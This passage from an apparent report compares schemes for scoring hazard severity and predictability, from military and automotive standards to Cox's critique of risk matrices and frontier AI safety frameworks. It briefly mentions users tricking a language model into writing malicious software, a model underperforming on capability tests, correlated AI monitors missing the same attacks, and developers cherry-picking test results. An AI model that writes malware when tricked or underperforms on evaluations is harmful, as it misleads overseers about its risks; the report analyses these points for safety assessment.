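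Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, tries to settle the category by calculation. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Smith assumes that the software always fails, that each hardware safeguard fails once in 10,000 times, and that operators err once in 1,000. If an accident is then certain, the software is in category 1. If one operator stands in the way, the probability is 1 in 1,000, which points to category 2. If two independent hardware safeguards stand in the way, it is

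1 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

or one in 100 million. Unfortunately, this result fits Smith's models of both category 2 and category 3. For a catastrophic accident, that choice decides whether anybody has to analyse the code.

Smith also tried the method on an imaginary launcher that might fire by accident. If the software always failed, the probability of an accidental launch was about one in a million, so Smith chose category 2. If the software failed one time in ten, the probability fell to about four in a trillion, which pointed to category 3. The category therefore depended on the software's failure probability, which the Department considers impossible to estimate. Assuming that the software always fails avoids that problem, but multiplying the probabilities still requires the safeguards to fail independently. Two safeguards that read the same faulty sensor give much less protection than the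 formula predicts.

Contractors have a financial reason to prefer a lower category, since analysing code is expensive. Smith acknowledges the saving and recommends extra hardware controls or operator checks to achieve it. Adding such safeguards can be good engineering, and Whitford gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose main flight software runs in three similar channels, each with three versions written in different programming languages. But a contractor could also save money by describing an ordinary safeguard as redundant. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' 2018 guide, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks*, also lets projects adjust the required tasks if both the buyer and the developer approve.

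A correct index helps only if the project does the work that the index requires. Whitford observed that military projects often stopped their safety analysis once they had assigned the index, then labelled some requirements "safety" and tested those. At best, this is the work required for index 3. For software with index 1 or 2, it leaves an official to accept a high or serious risk of unknown size.

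The ordinary military risk matrix has similar problems. For their MIT thesis, *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, Gregorian and Yoo (2021) interviewed 23 people who work on defence risk, including safety engineers, managers and contractors. Some projects used experimental parts with no reliability data, so managers had to make up the failure estimates. Organisations on the same project sometimes used grids of different sizes or calculated probability differently. Interviewees also described a culture of "pencil-whipping", in which staff filled in risk forms because they had to, not to reduce risk.

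Gregorian and Yoo would replace probability with the effectiveness of the safeguards. They rank design changes that reduce the hazard above devices that detect trouble and prompt a response, and rank those devices above training and written procedures. It is easier for an assessor to check which of these safeguards a system has than to check an invented probability. Like the control category, though, the score describes what protects people from a failure, not how well anyone can foresee it. And a safeguard can rank highly only against scenarios that analysts have already found.

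Khlaaf recommends the military standard as a foundation for AI risk frameworks but identifies two obstacles. The first is that many of the techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as automated code analysis and mathematical proof that the code does what it should, do not transfer to machine learning. An engineer could read every line of a model's training program without finding out how the model will behave, because the design does not determine what the model learns, only how it learns. Khlaaf wrote in 2023 that equivalent techniques were undeveloped or still in progress. The second obstacle is that general-purpose models have no single function to classify, so Khlaaf wants each intended use assessed separately. The same model could be in category 4 when it summarises maintenance reports for a technician and in category 1 when it operates the machinery.

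### Exposure and controllability in cars

The car industry has a more detailed scheme, and *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using it to supplement the military one. ISO 26262 is an international standard on dangerous malfunctions in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Engineers give each hazardous event three scores:

- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive).
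- Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and measures how often a car is in the situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. E4 means more than 10% of its operating time.
- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm, through C2, where at least 90% could, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

Each scale also has a zero for cases that need no further safety work under the standard. The three scores determine an "automotive safety integrity level" from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard uses a table for this, but adding the three scores gives the same result. A total of 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. For lower totals, the manufacturer's normal quality control is enough.

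A fault that makes the steering wheel turn by itself on a main road could kill someone (S3), and cars spend much of their time on such roads (E4). If most drivers could not hold the wheel (C3), the total is 10 and the level is D. If engineers fitted a weaker motor that 95% of drivers could overpower, controllability would improve to C2 and the level would drop to C. If 99% could overpower it, the level would be B. The weaker motor improves the driver's chance of recovering from the fault but does not make the fault easier to foresee.

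Exposure measures how often a car is in a situation where a fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs. Two parking systems have the same exposure if their owners park equally often, even if one system fails every day and the other fails once a century. As in the military scheme, engineers can classify the hazard without knowing the failure rate. The classification then sets a target rate. At level D, the usual target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation. For software, the level determines which design and testing methods engineers should use.

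Controllability is closest to the ability to step in, which the previous section distinguished from predictability. It depends on a person who is watching and knows what to do, so it is of little use for a driverless car whose passengers are asleep. Every serious malfunction of such a car would be rated C3 unless another road user could avoid the harm or the car had a backup system, which engineers would have to assess separately.

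### Scenarios nobody has found

A car can also be dangerous when nothing in it is broken. Its camera may work as designed and still miss a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise from the limits of a sensor or an algorithm, or from foreseeable misuse by the driver.

The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. A white lorry against a bright sky is an unknown, hazardous scenario until someone identifies it, such as a test driver. It is then known and hazardous, and developers can add a radar or prevent the system from working in such light. If they can then show that the car handles the scenario safely, it becomes known and not hazardous. Scenarios that are unknown and not hazardous need no action, but developers cannot tell in advance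 which unknown scenarios these are.

Here the second question does concern predictability, in the sense of whether developers already know the scenario, and their response depends on the answer. They deal with known hazards by analysis and redesign, and search for unknown ones by driving long distances or simulating unusual situations.

The difficulty is that nobody can put a particular scenario in the unknown group, because writing it down makes it known. Developers can only estimate how much danger remains there. The earlier formula for the chance of seeing no failure, e^(−φT), works for distance too, with T in kilometres and φ as the rate of undiscovered hazards per kilometre. To be 95% confident that the rate is below φ, developers need a distance long enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

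e^(−φT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/φ

Showing that such hazards occur less than once in a million kilometres therefore takes about three million kilometres of driving without a new one. Ten test cars each covering 500 km a day would need 600 days. The result holds only for the software version tested and for roads and weather like those in the test. A software update or a move to another country can create new unknown scenarios.

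### Strength of knowledge

ISO 21448 separates known scenarios from unknown ones, but assessors can know about a scenario and still have little idea how probable it is. Terje Aven and Roger Flage, risk researchers at the University of Stavanger in Norway, address this by grading the knowledge behind each probability. Aven describes a risk by four things:

(A′, C′, Q, K)

where A′ stands for the events that the assessor has listed, C′ for their consequences, Q for a measure of uncertainty (usually a probability) and K for the knowledge on which the other three rest. The first three correspond roughly to Kaplan and Garrick's scenario, damage and probability. Adding K makes it explicit that a probability depends on assumptions, and that these may be wrong.

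In 2009, Flage and Aven proposed four conditions for grading K, the knowledge behind a risk assessment. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree and people understand the processes well enough to model them accurately. It is weak if at least one condition clearly fails, for example because data are missing or experts disagree. Cases in between are medium. Assessors can then plot each risk on an ordinary risk matrix and colour its marker to show the grade.

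The backup program from the beginning of the report has an estimated 1% chance a year of deleting everything, at a cost of $2 million. Suppose that a fire in the company's server room has the same probability and would cost the same. On a risk matrix, the two are in one cell. Aven and Flage's questions separate them:

| Question | Server-room fire | Backup program |
|---|---|---|
| Are the assumptions reasonable? | Yes: the building is like those in insurers' records | Doubtful: staff assume that future nights will be like past ones |
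| Are there plenty of reliable data? | Yes: records of thousands of buildings | No: a few years of one program |
| Do experts agree? | Broadly | No: one says once in 11 years, another once in 1,000 |
| Do people understand how it happens? | Yes | No: nobody had imagined the failure |
| Strength of knowledge | Strong | Weak |

The grade can change the decision. Aven has suggested accepting a risk when its probability is below the limit and the knowledge behind it is strong, and reducing the risk when the probability is only moderately below the limit and the knowledge is not strong. When the knowledge is weak, even a wide margin should count for little. Suppose the company tolerates a 2% yearly chance of losing $2 million. It can leave the server room as it is, but should take a precaution against the backup program failing, such as keeping a second copy that the program cannot reach. That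 copy helps even if the program fails in a way nobody has thought of.

Strength of knowledge measures scenario knowledge, particularly the grounds for probabilities. It does not measure how well single cases can be predicted. For example, knowledge about a fair die is strong on all four questions, even though individual rolls are unpredictable.

The main weakness of the scheme is that it relies on judgement. Assessors grade their own knowledge, and experts who agree may all have made the same mistake. The scale is also coarse at the bottom. Since one clear failure is enough for a "weak" grade, a risk with poor data but well-understood causes can get the same grade as one that nobody understands. Nearly every risk from a new technology might be graded weak, which would be accurate but would not help anyone decide which to tackle first. A weak grade also does not indicate whether the estimated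 probability is too high or too low.

### Stirling's grid

Andy Stirling, a researcher in science policy at the University of Sussex, drops the severity score altogether. In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*, Stirling argues that governments press scientific advisers to reduce every problem to a single calculated risk. The alternative is a grid that asks how good people's knowledge is on two points, the outcomes that are possible and the probability of each. The position in the grid suggests which methods to use:

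| | Outcomes are clear | Outcomes are disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities have a sound basis | Risk: calculate and compare expected results | Ambiguity: bring the people who disagree into the assessment |
| Probabilities lack a sound basis | Uncertainty: compare scenarios and test how far the answer depends on assumptions | Ignorance: monitor, experiment and keep choices reversible |

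Knight's champagne producer faces risk, because bursting bottles are a familiar outcome with a known rate. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati give an example of uncertainty, in which users trick a language model into writing malicious software. Ambiguity can arise even after an event, when what happened is clear but people disagree about whether it was harmful or which effects should count. More data on frequencies would not resolve that disagreement.

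Both axes concern scenario knowledge, but separating them is useful because they call for different work. An assessor who lacks probabilities can collect records, while one who lacks a list of outcomes doesn't know what to record. Stirling does not intend every problem to fit into one of the four cells, and a large problem can have parts in all of them, so the grid is better for choosing methods than for assigning classes. It also doesn't measure how bad the harm could be, so it would put a mysterious fault in a toy in the same cell as a mysterious fault in a reactor.

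### Confidence and likelihood in climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has the most widely read scheme for rating how likely something is separately from how much is known about it. Its likelihood scale defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" as at least 90% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. Its confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, without numerical definitions. Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how far the studies and experts agree.

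Confidence can be high even when a result is unlikely. A fair die has only a one in six chance of landing on six, and the evidence for that figure is excellent. Low confidence, likewise, does not make a result unlikely. In its 2021 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. It added that it could not rule out a rise of nearly two metres, but it had low confidence in that projection because scientists do not understand well enough how ice sheets might collapse. An engineer who designs a sea wall needs both statements. A single probability distribution would have hidden which part of the forecast was well studied and which depended on poorly understood ice.

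The IPCC's guidance discourages authors from attaching likelihood terms to findings in which they have little confidence. This keeps unfounded probabilities out of the reports, but it can also leave the worst outcomes without a probability, even though planners still have to decide, for example, how high to build a sea wall.

Readers also misunderstand the likelihood terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por reported in 2009 that people who read sentences from an IPCC report took these terms to be less extreme than the IPCC intended, interpreting "very likely" as a probability well below 90%. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the problem. Confidence levels are harder to clarify this way because they aren't defined by numbers.

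### Which schemes score predictability

When these schemes score predictability, they score scenario knowledge or something close to it. None measures capability foresight, run-to-run consistency or failure foresight.

| Scheme | What it scores beside severity | What the result decides | Does it score predictability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E software matrix | The software's control over dangerous hardware | How deeply engineers analyse and test the software | No: it scores autonomy |
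| Gregorian and Yoo | How effective the safeguards are | Which risks need more protection | No: it scores the chance of preventing harm |
| ISO 26262 | Time spent in the dangerous situation, and people's ability to avoid harm | How strict the safety requirements are | No: it scores exposure and the chance of recovery |
| ISO 21448 | Whether developers know the scenario | Whether to redesign the system or search for more scenarios | Yes: scenario knowledge |
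| Aven and Flage | Likelihood, and the strength of the knowledge behind it | Whether to rely on the probability when accepting a risk | Yes: scenario knowledge, mainly of probabilities |
| Stirling | Knowledge of outcomes and of probabilities, with no severity score | Which methods of assessment to use | Yes: scenario knowledge, in two parts |
| IPCC | Likelihood and confidence, with severity left to the finding itself | How authors word a finding | Partly: how well evidence supports the forecast |

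## The case for and against a separate predictability score

Some safety fields record how much assessors know about a hazard as well as how much harm it could do. The argument for doing the same with frontier AI models runs as follows:

1. Two systems can have the same expected harm even though people know far more about one than about the other.
2. That difference in knowledge should change what people do.
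3. A single combined score hides the difference.
4. Severity and predictability should therefore have separate scores.

The argument mainly concerns one of the four senses of predictability: scenario knowledge, or how well assessors know the routes to harm and their probabilities.

### Two systems that fail once in 1,000 tasks

Suppose that system A causes a serious failure in 0.1% of tasks. Its owner has records of millions of tasks, so the rate is beyond doubt, and failures strike at random. System B is new. Its developer sees a 1% chance that it contains a flaw that makes 10% of tasks fail. Without the flaw, it never fails. B's average failure rate is

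0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.001, or 0.1%

An assessor who multiplies probability by damage will therefore score the two alike, with one expected failure each in 1,000 tasks.

A has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure. The chance of at least one failure is about 63%, but six or more are very unlikely. B has a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of having the flaw, in which case about 100 tasks fail (1,000 × 0.10).

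Now suppose that each system passes 50 tests in a setting where failures do no damage. A's estimate stays at 0.1%, because 50 more tasks add nothing to a record of millions. For B, a flawed version would pass all 50 tests with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.0052, and a sound version would certainly pass. Bayes' theorem gives

P(flaw, given 50 passes) = (0.01 × 0.0052) / (0.01 × 0.0052 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.000052

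A flawed system fails 10% of tasks, so B's estimated failure rate is now about 0.0005%, nearly 200 times lower than before. If B had failed even one test, the developer would have known it was flawed, and the estimate would have risen to 10%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tasks | 63% | 1% |
| Failures in a bad run of 1,000 tasks | A handful | About 100 |
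| Estimated rate after 50 clean tests | 0.1% | 0.0005% |
| Estimated rate after one failed test | 0.1% | 10% |

*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) recounts a similar case that the economist John Maynard Keynes found in 1921. An urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and nobody knows the mixture. A person might treat every mixture, from no red balls to 100, as equally likely, or might treat each ball as equally likely to be red or black. Both approaches give a 50% chance that the first ball drawn is red. But the chance that the first ten balls are all red, with none put back, is 1 in 11 on the first approach and 1 in 1,024 on the second.

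Premise 1 is therefore sound. Ranking options by average frequency can even favor the worse one. A company that could survive a few failures but not 50 should prefer A to B even if A's failure rate were 0.2%. The risk analyst Tony Cox makes the general point in *Some limitations of frequency as a component of risk* that the less frequent of two equally severe risks is not necessarily the better one.

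### What the owner should do differently

To test premise 2, suppose that each failure costs $10,000 and that either system saves its owner $15,000 over 1,000 tasks. Each has an expected loss of $10,000, so each is worth $5,000 to the owner. Running the 50 harmless tests first does not change A's value. B will pass them 99% of the time and then be worth nearly $15,000. If it fails, the owner can abandon it and lose nothing. B's value with testing averages about $14,800, so the owner should be willing to pay up to $9,800 to test B and nothing to test A.

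The owner could also use B on one task at a time and stop at the first failure, which limits the damage to one failure instead of 100. Stopping A after a failure doesn't help, because its next task is no riskier than the last. The sensible precautions for A are to keep a reserve fund and work steadily to lower its failure rate.

This cautious approach works only if the owner can react between tasks, which is often impossible with AI models because many copies run at once. If 1,000 unrelated systems each had their own 1% chance of a flaw and did one task each, the number of failures would follow the same pattern as A's. But 1,000 copies of one model either all have the flaw or all lack it, so the owner faces a 1% chance of about 100 simultaneous failures. Buying more copies does not spread this risk.

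Premise 2 applies only when tests can reveal the flaw. Tests help with B because its flaw shows up in tests as often as in real use. If the flaw appeared only in real use, a flawed B would pass all 50 tests just as a sound one would, and the estimate would stay at 0.1%. The owner would still have reason to act differently, by limiting what B can damage or releasing it slowly, but more testing would not help.

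### What a combined score leaves out

Premise 3 is clearly true of expected harm, which is the same for A and B. But some other single figures differ between them, such as the chance of 50 or more failures in 1,000 tasks, which is practically zero for A and 1% for B.

That figure would still miss part of the difference in knowledge. Suppose a third system, C, does 1,000 tasks a day. Long records show that on one day in a hundred, at random, an overloaded network makes 10% of its tasks fail. If B also does 1,000 tasks a day, B and C have the same risk curve for any one day. But over a year, C will have three or four bad days, while B's days will be all bad or all good. After one good day, the owner can be almost certain that B's other days will be good too, but the forecast for C stays the same. A risk curve for a single day, even a complete one, does not show whether today's results are evidence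 about tomorrow's.

The premises together establish that assessors should record what they know, but not that the record should be a score from 1 to 5. That conclusion requires another premise, that busy assessors with interests of their own can assign such scores well enough to improve decisions. Most of the objections below concern this missing premise, but the one most firmly based in decision theory challenges premise 2.

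### Savage, Ellsberg and counting uncertainty twice

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a set of rules for rational choice. Anyone who follows them acts as if they assign a probability to every event and choose the option whose outcomes they value most on average. One of the rules, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options give the same result when some event happens, that result should not affect the choice between them.

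For a single task, Savage's decision-maker has no reason to prefer A to B, since both have a 0.1% chance of failing. The same holds for 1,000 tasks if nobody can learn along the way and the stakes are linear, meaning that 100 failures are 100 times as bad as one. B's average of 0.1% already includes the developer's doubt about the flaw, so an assessor who adds a penalty for that doubt counts it twice.

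Many people do not choose as Savage recommends. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which reasonable people depart from the rules deliberately. In the best known, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player can win $100 by betting on the colour of one ball:

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
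|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 |
| 2 | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| 4 | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People typically prefer bet 1 to bet 2, as if red were more likely than black, but they also prefer bet 4 to bet 3, as if black were more likely than red. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Together they also violate the sure-thing principle, because bets 3 and 4 are bets 1 and 2 with a win on yellow added to each.

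Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. Machina and Siniscalchi review experiments that found it among business owners, executives, actuaries and insurance underwriters as well as students. But it weakens considerably when people price each bet separately instead of choosing between two, and people tend to prefer unknown odds when they have only a small chance of avoiding a loss.

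The decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued against these choices by comparing two coin tosses, one to decide between bets 1 and 4 and the other to decide between bets 2 and 3. Someone who prefers 1 to 2 and 4 to 3 should prefer the first toss. But both tosses give a 50% chance of $100 whichever colour is drawn, so there is no reason to prefer either.

Defenders of ambiguity aversion have built it into formal rules. Under the best known, maxmin expected utility, a decision-maker who cannot settle on one probability considers a range and judges each option by its worst average result across that range. If experts put the chance of B's flaw anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, the decision-maker uses 5%. B's failure rate then counts as 0.5%, which makes B look five times worse than A.

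Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object that such rules lead to absurd behaviour when people make several decisions in a row, such as letting money already spent affect a later choice or turning down free information. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unclear. Maxmin is still a risky foundation for a predictability score, because refusing free information would be a problem for a regulator whose main tool is testing.

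The score can be justified without that foundation. The owner who gained $9,800 by testing B had exact probabilities and cared only about average cost, and Savage would have approved of buying the tests. The objection is therefore sound against adding a penalty for uncertainty when the choice is final and the stakes are linear, but not against recording how much more there is to learn. Stakes are often nonlinear, because 100 failures at once can overwhelm the people who would repair the damage from one.

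### If the two scores rise together

More capable models may be both more dangerous and harder to predict. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) notes that when two scales always show the same value, one is enough, so a separate predictability score would be useless if it always rose and fell with the severity score. How closely capability and behavioural variance are correlated in current models has to be measured.

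If severity and predictability are only partly correlated, a separate predictability score is still useful for the models where the two differ. If 80 out of 100 models got matching scores, the other 20 would include dangerous models that people understand well and mild ones that nobody understands, and these need different treatment. A bigger problem is that assessors might mark a model as unpredictable because it is capable. They would then be counting capability twice, so each score needs its own evidence.

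### Whose knowledge counts, and who can manipulate it

Because predictability depends on the observer, a developer and a regulator can score the same system differently. After 50 clean tests, B's developer estimates a failure rate of 0.0005%, while a regulator who has not seen the results still estimates 0.1%. The regulator can close that gap by obtaining the developer's records.

Developers who choose which evidence to hand over are harder to deal with. A system that fails one test in ten has a 59% chance of passing any five tests (0.9⁵). If its developer runs ten batches of five, at least one batch will almost certainly have no failures, and the developer can report that batch alone. A regulator can prevent this by requiring developers to register tests beforehand and report every result. Developers could also improve their Brier scores by choosing easy questions, so someone else should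 set the questions.

Ambiguity aversion is easier to justify here. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people avoid unknown odds because, outside the laboratory, an opponent can often manipulate the odds. A bettor is sensible to distrust a bet on an urn if the person offering the bet also filled the urn. A developer with money at stake is in a similar position to that person, so a regulator has good reason to assume the worst about evidence the developer withholds. That reason doesn't apply to questions that neither the developer nor the regulator can yet answer.

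Leaving predictability out of the classification also creates a bad incentive. If only proven danger counts against a model, a developer can get a better classification by not testing for danger. Scoring a model poorly when evidence is missing at least gives the developer a reason to run the tests.

### Cox's case against risk matrices

A scheme with two scores usually ends up as a grid, and Cox published a damaging criticism of risk matrices in 2008. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses an older edition of the US military's safety standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour. Another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the severity of a one-ounce spill is "negligible" and that of a ten-pound spill is "marginal" or worse. The matrix therefore rates the small leak medium and the large one high. In a week, however, the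 small leak releases

1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds

That is more than five times as much fuel as the leak with the higher rating.

Better labels cannot remove the problem entirely. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof. Severity is on one axis and probability on the other, each from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. Points with the same risk, such as 0.2, lie on a downward-sloping curve. Cell borders are horizontal or vertical, so the curve has to cut through cells. If a "high" cell shares a border with a "low" one, some points in the low cell have a greater risk than some points in the high cell.

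Cox set three conditions for a sensible matrix. Every high risk must exceed every low risk. A small increase in probability and severity must not move a hazard straight from low to high. And equal risks should get the same class, at least at the two extremes. Only one pattern for a 3 × 3 grid with three classes meets all three. The worst corner is high, every cell in the lowest row and column is low, and the remaining three are medium. The household matrix at the beginning of this report breaks this pattern in four cells. Correcting it would make a fatal house fire a low risk because it is rare, which few households would accept. But the result assumes evenly spaced scales. If each step is ten times the last, lines of equal risk become straight diagonals, and the household pattern fits much better.

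Risk matrices do worst when severe events are rare and mild ones common, as is usual. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) examines Cox's extreme case, in which a hazard's frequency equals a constant minus its severity. If the constant is 0.75 and a 2 × 2 grid divides each axis at 0.5, every "medium" hazard is a smaller risk than every "low" one, so the matrix ranks them less accurately than chance would.

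Vatanpour and colleagues then tried a matrix on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from blood transfusions. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), yet the matrix ranked no real infection above one that posed a greater risk. Such reversals appeared only when the researchers added invented infections that fitted the same trend. The "low" class also contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They advise using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them.

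Cox's proof applies only partly to a grid of severity against predictability. The proof compares a matrix with a true quantity, probability times severity, but multiplying severity by unpredictability gives no comparable quantity. Each cell of the grid can prescribe a type of work, as the US military's software matrix does, without ranking the systems by risk.

The grid still has the faults of coarse scales. Very different systems can share a cell, a tiny change near a border can move a system into another class, and assessors can interpret the same vague label differently. Reversed rankings also become possible again when a regulator uses the grid to decide which of 50 models to test first, because the correct order then depends on how much harm each test would prevent, and the grid can rank the models differently.

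*What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that working down a ranked list of priorities does not generally reduce risk the most when the benefits of different measures are uncertain and correlated. Suppose a company can afford two safeguards, and the top two on its list are monitoring programs built on the same AI model. Both will miss the same attacks, so replacing one with a lower-ranked safeguard of a different kind could prevent more harm.

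### Ways to combine the scores

Someone still has to turn the two scores into a decision. In the example below, severity runs from 1 (a typical loss of $10,000) to 5 ($100 million), with each level ten times the last. Unpredictability measures how far the real loss might exceed the typical one, from not at all at level 1 to tenfold at level 3 and a hundredfold at level 5. The last column adds a safety margin to the severity score, equal to half a level for each level of unpredictability above 1.

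| System | Severity | Unpredictability | Possible loss | Product | Maximum | Severity plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-understood controller in a chemical plant | 5 | 1 | $100 million | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| New assistant for financial traders | 3 | 3 | $10 million | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Experimental character in a video game | 1 | 5 | $1 million | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The product ranks the trading assistant first and the chemical plant level with the video game. Krisper explains that such results are common because the numbers on these scales only show order, so multiplying them makes no more sense than multiplying "high" by "moderate". If a scale includes zero, a single zero also makes the whole product zero. Adding the scores is just as arbitrary and gives different classes. On the car industry's scale, a hazard scoring 3, 4 and 1 for severity, exposure and controllability is in a stricter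 class than one scoring 3, 2 and 2, because the totals are 8 and 7, although both products are 12.

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers already multiply scores for a fault's severity, its frequency and how hard it is to detect, the last of which is similar to a predictability score. A deadly fault that is easy to detect might score 10 × 3 × 1 = 30, while a moderate fault that is harder to detect scores 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 and gets attention first. Krisper objects that detecting a hazard does not make it less severe. Detection does reduce the expected harm if someone can act on the warning in time, but the formula lowers the score even when no one can.

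Taking the maximum of the two scores prevents a good score from cancelling a bad one. But it still gives the game character and the chemical plant the same rating, and improving the lower score never changes that rating.

The safety margin gives the right order here because both scores are in money. It suits scenario knowledge, where ignorance means the loss could be larger than expected, but not run-to-run consistency, which doesn't convert naturally into dollars. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends an "ample buffer" for risks nobody has foreseen. Assessors should add the margin to the typical loss, since adding it to the worst credible loss would count the same uncertainty twice. Someone must also decide how large the margin should be, and total ignorance would justify almost any size.

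A lookup table assigns a duty to each pair of scores. It could require strong physical safeguards for the plant, a small first release for the trading assistant and more testing for the game character. Only this method preserves the distinction in premise 3, because the other three reduce the pair to one number. However, a 5 × 5 table needs 25 separate judgements, and people will argue over where to draw the borders. For frontier models, a lookup table is the better way to choose duties, and a margin is useful for the narrower question of whether a possible loss exceeds a fixed limit.

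### Numbers or scenarios

A complete probability distribution would make the predictability score redundant. A's distribution puts all the probability on a failure rate of 0.1%, while B's puts 99% on a rate of zero and 1% on a rate of 10%. These figures, together with how the copies share flaws, determine the value of testing, the chance of a disaster and the effect of running many copies. Kaplan and Garrick's second definition of risk already allows for such a distribution. A separate score is therefore worth having only where nobody can supply a trustworthy distribution, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can for frontier AI.

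*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, argues for trying to quantify risk so that regulators can compare risks, set measurable limits and judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost. One method it describes splits a typical cyber-attack into steps. Analysts estimate each step's chance of success from past attacks, and experts judge how much a model with given test results would raise that chance. A computer then simulates the attack many times to produce a range for the yearly damage. Another method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that influence it.

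Nobody can check the results against catastrophes that have not happened. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models also treat their estimates as independent, which is seldom justified. Suppose an attack has five steps and an AI model has a 50% chance of being able to do each. If these chances are independent, the probability that the model can complete the attack is about 3% (0.5⁵). If a model that can do one step can do them all, the probability is 50%. Ten estimates have 45 pairs that might be correlated, so adding detail can make the answer look more accurate while making it less reliable. Some teams use language models in place of scarce human experts, which adds the problem of using AI to estimate the danger of AI.

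Scenario methods avoid invented probabilities. A team describes in detail how a disaster could happen, then checks which safeguards would stop it. The team can find a missing safeguard this way even if nobody knows how likely the disaster is. But the method can't establish whether that safeguard should be funded ahead of another, and vivid scenarios may get more attention than likely ones.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the two approaches. It points out that nobody can estimate the probability of an event that nobody has imagined, so calculation has to begin with speculation. The proposal is modelled on an exercise in which the US government requires insurers to estimate their losses from a specific scenario. In one version, a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta scatters radioactive caesium on a light south-westerly wind at 11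 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. For AI, one group would write equally specific scenarios, a separate group of underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each, and the two groups would repeat the process. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors only for estimates of the right order of magnitude and a record of their assumptions.

The two camps are closer than they seem, because a quantitative model needs scenarios before it can have probabilities. They disagree mainly about how far to rely on the final number, and that depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage but the same answer about which safeguard helps most, so rough estimates may be good enough for choosing between safeguards. But a model that covers only some of the ways a disaster could happen tends to underestimate the total risk, so a result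 below the limit on acceptable risk is weak evidence of safety.

Assessors can use these methods to base a score for scenario knowledge on some evidence. If several independent teams estimate the yearly damage from a model and their answers lie within a factor of three, scenario knowledge is fairly good, provided the teams did not all rely on the same assumptions. If the answers differ by a factor of 1,000, or if each new workshop still finds a serious scenario that nobody had listed, scenario knowledge is poor, even if individual estimates look precise.

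## How frontier safety frameworks and AI rules treat the two questions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that classifies their most capable models by what the models can do. None of the frameworks scores models for predictability in any of its four senses. They partly allow for what the companies cannot foresee, through safety margins, repeated tests and conditions on release. In 2026, OpenAI also began to hold models back because of how they behaved in tests.

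### Why developers start from capability

Developers do not have to forecast the behaviour of a model that falls below a capability threshold. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, they do not need to know how consistently it would refuse. Google DeepMind uses this reasoning in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The company accepts the risk of any model that reaches none of its capability levels, because such a model should lack the skills to contribute much to a serious disaster.

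Capability is also easier to test than likelihood. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits its main categories to risks that tests can track closely. OpenAI notes that a kind of harm that has never happened may still need significant safeguards.

The inference is unreliable if the test understates what the model can do. A model may fail a hacking test because it refuses to try, or because the tester gave it poor tools. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, on the highest settings and with the best tools available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks in January, and by June users have built software around it that raises the figure to 50%. It would then have crossed a threshold set at 40%, even though the model itself had not changed.

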